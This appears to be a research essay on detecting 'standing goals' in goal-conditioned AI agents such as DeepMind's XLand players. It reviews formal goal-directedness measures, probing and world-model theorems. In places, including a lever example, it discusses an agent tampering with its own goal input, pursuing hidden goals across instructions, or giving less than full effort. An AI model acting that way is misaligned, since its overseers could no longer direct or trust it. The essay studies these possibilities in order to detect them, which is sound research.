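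Selective interference with goal changes would be better evidence of a standing goal than general resistance to them. In the model, R₀ doesn't depend on the input, so changing the input leaves the standing goal in place. An agent whose current goal is to hold the purple sphere might block new instructions simply because they would end its work on that goal, which would show attachment to a supplied goal. Suppose instead that the agent can press one of two buttons to choose its next instruction, and the two goals are equally easy, but one would take it past the yellow sphere. If it regularly chose that one, whatever its current goal, this would suggest that the sphere matters to the agent. When DeepMind changed XLand players' goals partway through an episode, the players had no such choice.

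### Formal measures

Several researchers have tried to replace judgments about particular behaviors with a single number. Their measures are based on different ideas of what a goal is, and none was designed specifically to find standing goals.

#### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's two stances into rival statistical models. A "device" is a rule that maps the latest input and action to the next action. An "agent" is a system that pursues a goal and takes one of the best available actions most of the time. Let M_d be the probability that the mixture of all devices assigns to the observed actions, and M_g the probability that the mixture of all agents assigns to them. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

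P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The test case was a triangle moving through a grid with four colored balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence overwhelmingly favored the device explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the evidence favored the agent explanation by about 900 to 1. The agent explanation was also favored when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because reaching it at all was difficult. When the triangle followed the walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" explained its path better than a desire to avoid them, which had seemed plausible at first.

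The result depends on which explanations the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. A model in which agents can change goals explained this far better than any device model did, but a model with fixed goals did worse than the device models. An observer who didn't know about the goal input could therefore mistake a competent XLand player for a device when its goal changed. The measure would also need a list of candidate standing goals, since Orseau and colleagues considered only the four balloons.

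#### Adapting to different consequences

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that a measure based only on what a system does can classify it as purposeful when it succeeds only by luck. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe blocks water optimally, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

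In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should switch, and a system that never switches isn't choosing its direction because of the cheese.

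The same approach can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. If an agent values an outcome for its own sake, it must keep adapting to changes in how it can bring about the outcome, even after the experimenter removes all the outcome's further effects. It must also stop adapting when its own actions have no effects. In the sphere example, the experimenter would make touching the sphere lead to nothing, let the agent learn this, and then change what it takes to touch the sphere.

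This is the most direct of these tests for a standing goal, but it is hard to apply to a trained policy. Kenton and colleagues say that most learned policies aren't agents by their definition, because a frozen policy doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. By the same definition, the policy and its training process together are an agent, because retraining would produce a different policy. But retraining would optimize the designers' reward and could remove the goal under investigation. A policy that remembers what happened earlier in the episode can adapt without retraining, so the test should work best on changes that such a policy can detect during the episode.

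#### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues ask how well a utility function predicts an agent's choices compared with random guessing. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it, which adds as few other assumptions as possible. Then they choose whichever of these policies best predicts the agent. For a utility function U and a policy π, the score is

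MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π*(D | o) − log(1/|D|) ) ],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions D, o is what the agent observes at each decision, |D| is the number of options, and π* ranges over the most random policies for U.

A mouse sees cheese on one side and can go left or right. If it moves randomly, it scores 0. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it always goes to the cheese, it scores the maximum of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends on how unlikely the behavior is to be an accident, not on whether the mouse moves toward the cheese or away from it.

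MacDermott and colleagues note that a goal-conditioned agent gets full credit only if the utility function can depend on the instruction. Suppose a player is told to approach the purple sphere half the time and to avoid it the other half, and always obeys. It scores 0 with a utility function over the sphere alone and 0.69 with one that includes the instruction. Comparing these two scores is a simple way to look for a standing goal. The invented agent that detours 17 times in twenty scores about 0.27 for the yellow sphere when the instruction is left out and its behavior is treated as a single two-way choice.

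However, the score can't show that the agent wants the sphere for its own sake, because a sphere that is only useful for reaching another goal could score just as well. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent looks at least as goal-directed toward that step as toward the outcome. They call such steps "pseudo-terminal goals".

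Experiments in a small grid with a cliff show another problem. As the target region grew from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, the score for the true reward fell, because success became easier. The score stayed higher when the method chose the utility function. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower utility function that rewarded only those squares explained its route better. In effect, the method had found a more specific goal than the designers had set. For the same reason, a policy that always parks a robot arm on the left might look as though it wanted the arm there.

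The score also depends on which variables the researcher thinks to include, and it can change with the environment. If the variables are the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide about goal-directedness, so a low score doesn't rule out a goal.

Xu and Rivera propose a related measure in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). They compare two ways of generating random policies, the first of which favors goal-directed policies more than the second, and measure how much more likely the first is to produce the agent's policy. This measure also scores how goal-directed the policy is but doesn't distinguish supplied goals from standing ones.

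#### Use of available capabilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate failing to try from being unable. Their measure is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random]),

where R_π is the agent's actual return, R_random is what random actions would earn, and R_full is what the agent would earn if it used all its relevant capabilities. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as it could, even if it performed badly.

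In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a language model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. Each measurement of a block was off by around 10%, so a careful model would measure several times. To estimate R_full, they asked each model only to estimate a block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated which blocks it would choose with errors of that size. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task, and a longer context didn't explain the decline. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The models tested were available in spring 2025, so the scores are out of date.

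The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a somewhat stable property of a model. But a consistent level of effort isn't a standing goal, since an agent could consistently put in high or low effort while pursuing only the goals it is given.

A low goal-directedness (GD) score could be indirect evidence of a standing goal if the agent's abilities don't explain the loss. Everitt and colleagues say they measure only how directed a model is toward the goal in its prompt. They suggest that training to keep answers short could compete with stacking blocks carefully, much as an animal weighs its goal against saving energy. The score doesn't show what the agent gave up reward for, and a small sacrifice may barely change it. For example, if random play earns nothing and an XLand player that could earn 600 earns 594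 because it visits the sphere, its GD is 0.99.

### Is there an objective answer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that these measures can't give an objective answer, because a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself. This supports the fourth candidate answer to what the XLand player wants, that the only fact is which description predicts best.

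Their central objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, the agent might be drawn to that particular yellow sphere, to spheres, or to yellow things. An experimenter can put a yellow cube on one side and a green sphere on the other, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. R₀ is therefore hard to state exactly, but some answers are still better than others. For example, "it goes to yellow things" could correctly predict what the agent does in a new room where "it goes to that corner" fails.

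Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases concern agents that can't affect the outcome. If a mouse is in a room with no cheese, walking around at random is as good a strategy as any. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every policy a score of 0 here. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score, so technically all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. If we read the score as evidence, this seems harmless, because we can't learn whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it in a room without any. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that draws in the mouse whichever way it moves, and argue that whether the mouse has any influence depends on how the researcher models the situation.

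Other agents cause a more practical difficulty. If one mouse sees another move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Calculating how each should respond to the other quickly becomes intractable. XLand games often include several players, and a detour to the yellow sphere might be a feint, so a first experiment should use a room with only one player.

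Looking for a goal inside the network has problems too. Two networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, so a method that detects the goal in one may miss it in another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. They also cite a study of mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task, and argue that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A network trained on many goals might likewise learn a general way to track progress toward whichever goal it receives.

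Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals can be read from a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then trained other classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The second group did no better than chance, which is evidence against goals having a simple signature in the weights. But the networks sorted data points and took no actions in an environment. Reading the activity of one agent while it works is also a different and probably easier problem.

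Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents interact in realistic simulations with changing constraints to see when persistent behavior emerges. This avoids defining a goal in advance, though an observer would still need to work out why the behavior persisted.

### Combining behavior with probes

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* combines behavioral tests with measurements inside a model. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time toward a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance. Its accuracy fell as the grids grew larger and the walls denser.

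In the layout with a useless key and no door, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% went toward the key. Another layout had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% when there was no key. This resembles a leftover drive, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the route with the key was no longer than the other, and the fall in success was small. The prompt also explained what the key symbol meant, so the agent may have taken the key as a hint.

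To find out how the agent represented the grid, the researchers trained probes, small networks that predict what is in each square from the model's internal activity. The better kind of probe was right for about 70% of squares. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even in the largest grids. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal could therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of where things were.

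Probing an agent's internal map helps when testing whether it will give up reward for a standing goal, because an agent that loses reward on a detour may have the wrong map. If a probe showed that the agent had correctly located both its goal and the direct route, and it still went to the yellow sphere, a standing goal would be a more plausible explanation.

The decoded maps are far from conclusive. They predicted the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, averaging 82.5% accuracy against about 87%. The agent may also choose its moves without using the information that a probe can read. To test whether it uses that information, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain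 positions in the text.

The probes classified each square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. They had no category for a key, and the researchers used them on grids without keys. Applying them to the useless-key layouts would show whether the network represents the key's square much as it represents the goal. A match could still reflect a mistaken belief about what the agent had to reach.

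## Whether a goal-conditioned policy is one agent or many

Fixing the goal input g turns the policy π(a | s, g) into an ordinary policy that depends only on the state. Each goal yields a different policy, so a network that accepts a thousand goals can count as a thousand policies stored in the same weights, and on this description there are as many agents as goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, writes the policy for a goal ψ as π_ψ.

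The augmented-state description, which Blier and Ollivier pointed out, has only one agent. It treats each state-goal pair (s, g) as a single state and uses one reward function for all the pairs. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) notes that a policy optimal for this enlarged problem is also optimal for the original one.

### Two goals on a short track

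Suppose a track has three squares in the order A, M, B. The agent starts on M with the instruction A or B, and it earns 1 for entering the named square, which ends the episode. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The family description has two policies, an A-policy and a B-policy. For the A-policy, stepping left from M is worth 1 and stepping right is worth 0.81, because the agent then needs two more steps to reach A. For the B-policy, these values are swapped. The augmented-state description has one agent and six states, one for each combination of square and instruction. In the state (M, told A), stepping left is again worth 1 and stepping right 0.81.

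The numbers agree because no action leads from a "told A" state to a "told B" state. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* calls this condition "stationary goals". The enlarged world is two separate copies of the track, and nothing in one copy affects the value of anything in the other. We could multiply every reward in the "told B" copy by 1,000 without changing the best policy. We therefore can't infer from the single reward function whether the agent would rather be told A or B.

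On the family description, "its goal" can only mean the current goal, and the network as a whole has no goal. On the augmented-state description, the agent always has the same goal, which is to be on the square specified in the input. No behavior on this track could show which description is right. Satisfying the input also never requires the agent to give up any of the supplied goal here, so it doesn't count as a standing goal on either description.

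### The charge of incoherence

Suppose the agent earns 1 for every timestep on the named square, and someone sends it to A, then to B, then back to A. An observer who records only places might conclude that it prefers B to A and also A to B. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses an example from Steve Omohundro to show what is wrong with such preferences. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Taking these rides is a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better.

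But *consistencies as meta preferences* points out that the same trips make sense if the person lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose. The person's preferences are consistent once they depend on the day, just as the agent's are once they depend on the instruction. The agent gives a value of 1 to being at A when told A and to being at B when told B, and 0 to the other two pairs. This ranking has no cycle, and staying at A throughout would earn nothing while the instruction was B. The agent could fairly be called incoherent if it kept moving between A and B while the instruction stayed at A, because it would be losing reward for nothing.

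This defense can cover too many cases, because every sequence of actions fits some utility function. The research group AI Impacts concludes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that no behavior counts as incoherent if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like.

Adding the instruction introduces only one variable, which the experimenter controls, and lets us predict where the agent will go under a sequence of instructions nobody has tried. It is a more modest step than fitting a utility function to one finished history, which gives no new predictions.

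AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence still matters, since an agent does best by its own standards if it assigns consistent values to whatever it cares about and maximizes their expected sum. For a goal-conditioned agent, this creates pressure against going in circles under one instruction, but not pressure to prefer one instructed goal over another overall, because the agent loses nothing by obeying different instructions at different times. Someone could drain its battery by alternating the instructions, but that would matter to the agent only if the supplied goals gave it a reason to save power.

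### What the policies could share

The policies in the family share their weights, but this is weak evidence that they form one agent. An engineer could train a separate network for each goal and add a switch that selects the right one, and the result could behave identically on those goals. Shared weights matter mainly during training, when learning about one goal improves performance on another, and when the agent is given a goal it hasn't seen before.

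Memory that persists when the goal changes connects the policies more closely. For example, an agent that passes a purple sphere on its way to a yellow cube can go straight back if it is next told to hold the sphere. The policies could also share a model of how the world works, or a preference for some outcome under every goal. Of these, only the shared preference would be a standing goal.

### Extracting a world model from choices

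Jonathan Richens and three coauthors at Google DeepMind prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable goal-conditioned policy encodes a model of its environment. This world model is an estimate, with bounded error, of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other.

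The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. A bounded goal-conditioned agent is a policy π that satisfies

P(success | π, ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P(success | ψ)

for every goal ψ of depth n or less, where the maximum is over all possible policies. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best policy would. The definition requires competence, but it doesn't require the agent to have rational preferences.

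To see how the extraction works, suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. An experimenter who doesn't know this rate lets the agent choose between two goals, having the door open on at most r of ten pushes or on more than r. The agent's first action shows its choice. When r is 6, "more than six" has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect agent chooses it. When r is 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches. The switch shows that the median number of openings is seven, which is true only if the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. Goals with more pushes give a narrower range. The experimenter never has to watch the agent push the door.

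An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ is still at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is competent at goals of depth 101, and at most 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Its model may still be poor for very rare events, because the error can be large relative to a tiny probability. If an agent is optimal only at goals for the next step, nobody can extract information about the probabilities from its choices.

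Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to these agents. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Weaker assumptions and patchier models

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state, if δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could decide between every pair of alternatives by coin toss, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents in fully visible environments.

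The result for partly hidden environments is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true state, which the agent may not see, and have no deadline. After its first choice, an agent can perform optimally by moving at random until it has made the required number of attempts, so it may achieve a goal without knowing it. It only has to know which alternative was more likely. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world.

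In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that under partial observation, even an agent that does well only on average needs a memory that distinguishes between pasts with clearly different futures. The proof treats each prediction as a bet. Suppose an agent falls 9% short of the best possible success rate on a certain bet. If the alternatives have probabilities of 90% and 10%, it can choose the wrong one only about 10% of the time, but if the probabilities are 55% and 45%, it can do so about half the time. Good performance therefore requires the agent to make the distinctions that matter for its goals, but not others.

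*World Models in Pieces* (2026) suggests that agents may need accurate models only of the transitions that decide whether they succeed. For example, an XLand agent could know a lot about ramps but little about anything its goals never depended on.

### Shared knowledge without shared preference

These theorems concern what the agent knows. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Richens and colleagues takes the goal as given and infers the model, so it can't be used to discover a goal.

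It could also miss a standing goal. An agent that always touched a yellow sphere before pushing the door would succeed just as often, because the goal has no deadline. The experimenter would get the same 70% from this agent as from one with no goal involving spheres. In XLand, where every timestep counts, the same detour would reduce the agent's reward.

The theorem depends only on behavior, so it doesn't require one model in one network. The engineer's collection of separate networks would satisfy it too if each network was competent at its own goal. The experimenter has to combine choices made under many goals, so the theorem shows that the whole family encodes the model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

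A world model makes an agent easier to retarget because it contains the information needed to plan for any well-defined objective. But this is true whether the objective comes from a standing goal or from the input.

Nayebi also proves that some mixtures of tasks require an agent to track which regime it is in, and compares the internal variables that do this to basic functions of emotion. Such a variable could persist when the goal input changes and affect behavior under many goals, but it would still be information about the agent's situation. We would need further evidence to call it a preference.

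### Combining goals and combining behavior

A list of separate policies doesn't specify what to do when two goals apply at once. Abel and Ho illustrate the problem with a rat and three pieces of cheese. In one situation, the rat's goal is to reach a big yellow cheese and a small blue one; in another, the big cheese and a small pink one. If we average the two best routes, the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, but if we combine the goals before planning, it collects both small pieces on its way to the big one.

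Giving an agent two goals at once could distinguish a goal-conditioned network from a set of separate skills. Suppose an agent has practiced "hold the purple sphere" and "stay near the yellow cube" separately, and now receives both. If it carries the sphere to the cube, it has combined the goals, but if it hesitates between them, it may only be blending two learned behaviors. Success would show only that the agent can interpret a new combination of instructions, because both goals came from outside.

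How an agent combines goals is another way to tell a standing goal from a habit. If an agent wants to touch a yellow sphere under every instruction, it should plan a route that serves both the sphere and the supplied goal. When the supplied goal moves to the other side of the room, the best time to visit the sphere may change, and the agent should adjust its route. An agent acting from habit is more likely to interrupt the new route the same way as before, even where a small change of plan would have shortened the detour.

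### When the two descriptions disagree

A goal-conditioned policy can be described as a family of agents, one for each goal, or as a single agent whose state includes the current goal. These descriptions are equivalent when the goal stays fixed, but they can disagree if the agent can change its own goal input. Suppose the agent is instructed to reach square A, which is ten steps away, while square B is one step away. A lever beside the agent changes the instruction to B. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the instructed square, and the discount factor is 0.9. For the A-policy, walking to A is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and pulling the lever is worth nothing if the B-policy then takes over. For the single agent, pulling the lever and stepping onto B is worth 0.9. The family description therefore predicts that the agent walks to A, while the augmented-state description predicts that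 it pulls the lever.

The relative size of the rewards now matters too. If success at B gave 1,000 times as much reward as success at A, the single agent would pull the lever even if B were 50 steps away. Its reward function would then rank the instructions themselves. If an agent could never affect its instructions during training, that training gives no direct evidence about which prediction the network would match or whether it would tamper with its goal input.

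The descriptions also stop fitting if the agent carries commitments from one instruction to the next. Suppose an agent has nearly finished a tower when its instruction changes to going to B. The B-policy would leave at once, and so would the single agent with a reward function over the current state and instruction, since finishing the tower no longer earns reward. If the agent finishes the tower first, an earlier instruction is still affecting what it does. To describe it as one agent with consistent preferences, we would have to include its past instructions in the state. If it finishes the tower only when someone has previously told it to build one, it is acting on an old supplied goal. A standing goal becomes a more plausible explanation if it also stops to build towers when nobody has ever asked for one.

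## What XLand agents do whatever their goal is

Trained XLand agents show several habits across many different goals. When they don't know how to reach a goal, they move objects around until it is met, then stop. They also seek out other players, tag players holding something relevant, and increasingly avoid competing for an object when another would do. Any of these habits could indicate a standing goal, but each could also come from what XLand training rewarded.

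### Goals, gadgets and memory

An XLand goal combines facts, called predicates, using "and", "or" and "not". Each predicate applies one of four relations (near, on, see and hold) to a pair of objects, players or floors. Stooke and colleagues list 212 predicates. A goal might be "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent while near a yellow sphere". Each alternative is called an option, and the player earns a reward of 1 in every timestep when all the predicates of at least one option are true.

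A player sees only its own goal, so it has to infer the other players' goals from their behavior. It also carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other tags an object or a player, which removes it from the world for three seconds and then returns it to where it started.

The agent's network has a memory that receives the camera image and readings of whatever the player is holding, but not the goal. A goal-attention module uses the goal to select relevant information from this memory. The module also estimates the future reward from the whole goal and from each option for meeting it, and switches to a single option if its estimated reward is higher than the current plan's. In one episode, the player had three options and was about to put a black pyramid on an orange floor, which was one of them. About 2.5 seconds in, it saw a yellow sphere. The estimate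 for "black pyramid near yellow sphere" jumped, and the player took the pyramid to the sphere instead. So it had no lasting preference for the orange floor, although the designers had built this comparison of options into the network.

Stooke and colleagues describe the memory as the goal-invariant part of the agent's reasoning. The memory can produce goal-independent behavior just by keeping track of the room, which helps with almost any goal. A standing goal could also be in the layers that choose actions, because they use the same weights for every goal.

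### What the training paid for

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each a population learning in parallel. Most randomly generated tasks would have taught these agents nothing, so a filter selected the useful ones. For each proposed task, the agent played ten trial episodes and a player acting at random played another ten. The filter accepted the task if three conditions held:

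- The agent was unlikely to score high, so the task wasn't too easy.
- The agent was likely to do better than the random player.
- The random player did badly.

The exact thresholds differed between agents and changed during training. From time to time, a copy of a stronger agent, with slightly altered thresholds, replaced a weaker one. In an experiment based on the third generation, removing the filter reduced the agents' scores on their weaker tasks by about 65%.

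The second condition keeps out impossible tasks, because an agent can't beat random play if nobody can score. The third should keep out many tasks whose goal already holds at the start and is hard to disturb, since a random player would score well on those. Agents therefore trained mostly on tasks in which acting raised their score. They had no practice with impossible goals and probably little with goals that only required leaving things alone.

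The first two generations trained instead on |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, which rewards a player each time it meets its goal or undoes it. Stooke and colleagues call this self reward-play. Suppose a player's goal is to be near the purple sphere, and it gets there at step 300 of 900. If it stays, it earns about 600 under the ordinary reward but only 1 under self reward-play. If it leaves or returns every ten steps, it earns about 300 under the ordinary reward and about 60 under self reward-play. The first two generations therefore learned to keep leaving and returning, which would later earn them only half the ordinary reward they could get by staying.

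Self reward-play was meant to get agents to explore. An agent can't see its reward, so if it might already be in a rewarding state, moving things around risks losing that reward. Self reward-play removes this reason for caution. By the end of the second generation, the best agent earned at least some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but it was much worse at keeping its goals satisfied. Its median score was 79% of a reference level based on other trained agents, compared with 112% for the final agent, which trained on the ordinary reward.

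Each new generation started from scratch but spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous one, a method called distillation. Habits from self reward-play could have reached the fifth generation this way. Stooke and colleagues applied the imitation only at steps that followed an unrewarded state. A third-generation agent therefore learned from its teacher what to do while the goal was unmet, but not the teacher's habit of undoing the goal once it was met.

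If self reward-play left any lasting tendency in the agents, we should therefore expect them to move things around while the goal isn't satisfied, and to disturb things much less once it is. But an agent that experimented only because experimenting works would behave the same way.

### Experimenting until something works

In one test, Stooke and colleagues put the agent in a large open room with three cubes. Its goal was to have the black and yellow cubes each near the purple cube but not near each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent began by bringing all three together. At about 10 seconds it looked over the arrangement, in which the black and yellow cubes were too close, and started moving the cubes again. It kept rearranging them until, at about 50 seconds, it happened on an arrangement that worked. It looked at the cubes again and left them where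 they were.

In another test, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but there was no ramp, whereas the training worlds always had a way up. The agent first moved around the raised block and then began throwing objects about. After about 5 seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid. DeepMind also published videos of the same agents reaching the pyramid in several other ways.

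Stooke and colleagues suggest two explanations for the throwing. The agent might have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it might have had a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when uncertain how to act. This habit would be useful in XLand, where moving objects can reveal something new or satisfy a goal by accident.

These case studies don't measure how often the method works. The agents failed at tasks that required using several ramps to climb several floors, and they never scored on another hand-made task that required using objects to reach a higher floor.

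This experimenting could be a skill learned from the ordinary reward, a habit left over from self reward-play, or a drive to change things for the sake of change. Such a drive would be a standing goal if the agent gave up reward to satisfy it.

If the agent had a strong drive for change, it should sometimes have disturbed the cubes again after solving the puzzle, but it didn't. In another task, it had to keep a sphere from reaching the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent kept lifting and dropping the sphere, earning reward only while it fell. The fifth-generation agent often trapped the sphere between its body and a wall, then stayed still for the rest of the episode. It evidently didn't value movement enough to risk losing reward by moving.

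The agent could still have a weak drive for change. If it valued a change less than the reward it would lose, it would stay still in a rewarding state and show the drive only when no reward was at stake. One XLand task, which rewards the agent just for staying where it starts, could reveal even a small preference. The published results show only that the agent earned some reward on this task, which it would have done even if it had wandered off after one step. The number of rewarded timesteps would show how much reward it lost through restlessness.

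It would be harder to tell whether throwing things when stuck is a useful skill or a residue of self reward-play. A direct test would train another five generations without self reward-play and see whether the agents still did it. Stooke and colleagues did train agents without self reward-play in an early-generation experiment, but they reported only that those agents earned any reward on a significantly smaller share of tasks. The residue explanation is therefore untested.

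There are some reasons to doubt that the habit came from self reward-play. Of the three generations that trained on the ordinary reward, only the third imitated a self reward-play agent directly, so the habit would have had to survive two more rounds of imitation to reach the fifth. DeepMind reports 200 billion training steps for each agent in the final generation, so the imitation phase was about 2% of the total. After that, training on the ordinary reward would have gradually removed any habit that reduced reward. But it would not have removed a harmless habit, and a useful one could have started with self reward-play and lasted because it increased reward.

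### Where experimenting fails

On a few percent of the test tasks, no agent ever scored. Almost all of these required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which can be impossible unless the other player cooperates. An impossible goal is a good place to look for a standing goal, but the published results don't describe how the agents behaved on these tasks. As with an empty goal input, the supplied reward is zero whatever the agent does, but an impossible goal has the same form as the goals used in training, so the network is less likely to react to it as an unfamiliar input. An agent that moved things around would tell us little, because it might still be trying to achieve the supplied goal. We would learn much more if it went to the same yellow sphere under a hundred different impossible goals.

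The agents also failed on some solvable tasks that were unlike anything in training. In one, they had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object, but they fell in and could not get out. Training worlds had no inescapable places, and Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agents assume they can't get trapped. If the agents had a general drive to keep their options open, we might expect them to be more careful near the chasm. But agents that have never met a trap may not recognize one, so they could have fallen in even if they had such a drive.

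In another task, the agent had to get a second player onto a particular floor. The second player's goal was to stay near the agent, so the agent only had to walk to the floor and let the other player follow. It never managed to do so. It couldn't see the other player's goal, so it would have had to test how that player reacted to its movements, and it didn't try.

The agent experiments with objects but not with other players, which limits how general its apparent curiosity can be. The task filter is a likely explanation. If agents could almost never influence where another player stood, they would have done no better than random play on tasks that depended on it, and the filter would have rejected those tasks. After another 100 million steps of training on this one task, which took about 30 minutes, the agent consistently led the other player to the floor. It learned this easily once it was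 rewarded for it, which is better explained by a missing skill than by a standing goal that had been getting in the way.

### Dealing with other players

Stooke and colleagues say that the agent seeks out another player to gather information about its state "irrespective of its goal". They also report that the agent tags a player who is holding an object related to the agent's own goal, whatever that player intends. They mention both behaviors only briefly and give no figures for how often either occurs or how much it hinders the agent.

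The simplest explanation for the first habit, checking on other players early, is that it gives the agent useful information. XLand goals often depend on what an opponent is near, holding or able to see, and other players can take or move the objects that a goal mentions, so checking on them early could improve the agent's score under many goals. But the agent might also check on them when nothing they do could affect its goal. To test this, an experimenter could give the agent a goal that depends on a single object, fix that object in place, and put a motionless second player some distance away. The case that the agent has a standing interest in other players would be stronger if it still went to the second player, losing rewarded timesteps, and did so even when it could already see that player from where it stood.

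Tagging depends more on the supplied goal. The agent tags a player who holds an object relevant to its goal, so a new goal should change whom it tags. If it had a standing goal of removing other players, it would tag them whatever they were holding. The agent can't see the other player's intention and doesn't take it into account, so it could lose reward by tagging a player who was about to help. But from the third generation onward, the filter selected more competitive games with stronger opponents. In such games, a player carrying the object the agent needs is usually a rival, so tagging first is a reasonable guess.

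#### Avoiding conflict

To study competition more systematically, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent, one every 10 billion training steps, and played each copy against all 13, including itself. In one game, the first player had to put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, and the second had to put the yellow sphere on a gray floor. Both spheres were equally far from the first player at the start, so the purple one's only advantage was that the second player didn't need it.

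As training went on, the agent avoided conflict more and more, although this didn't necessarily increase its reward in this game. Its performance against a copy of itself stayed about the same. Early copies, which didn't avoid conflict, earned less and less as their opponents became better trained.

The agents seem to prefer peace even when it has no practical benefit, but they may instead have come to prefer purple spheres or one side of the room. In the game as described, the uncontested sphere was always purple. If there was only one world, it also always started in the same place. The main text says that each pairing played in 1,000 different worlds, while the appendix says that this particular game used one world and 1,000 episodes per pairing. Swapping the colors and positions would show which explanation is right. Making the purple sphere the contested one would also help, since the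 agent would then have to watch where its opponent was going.

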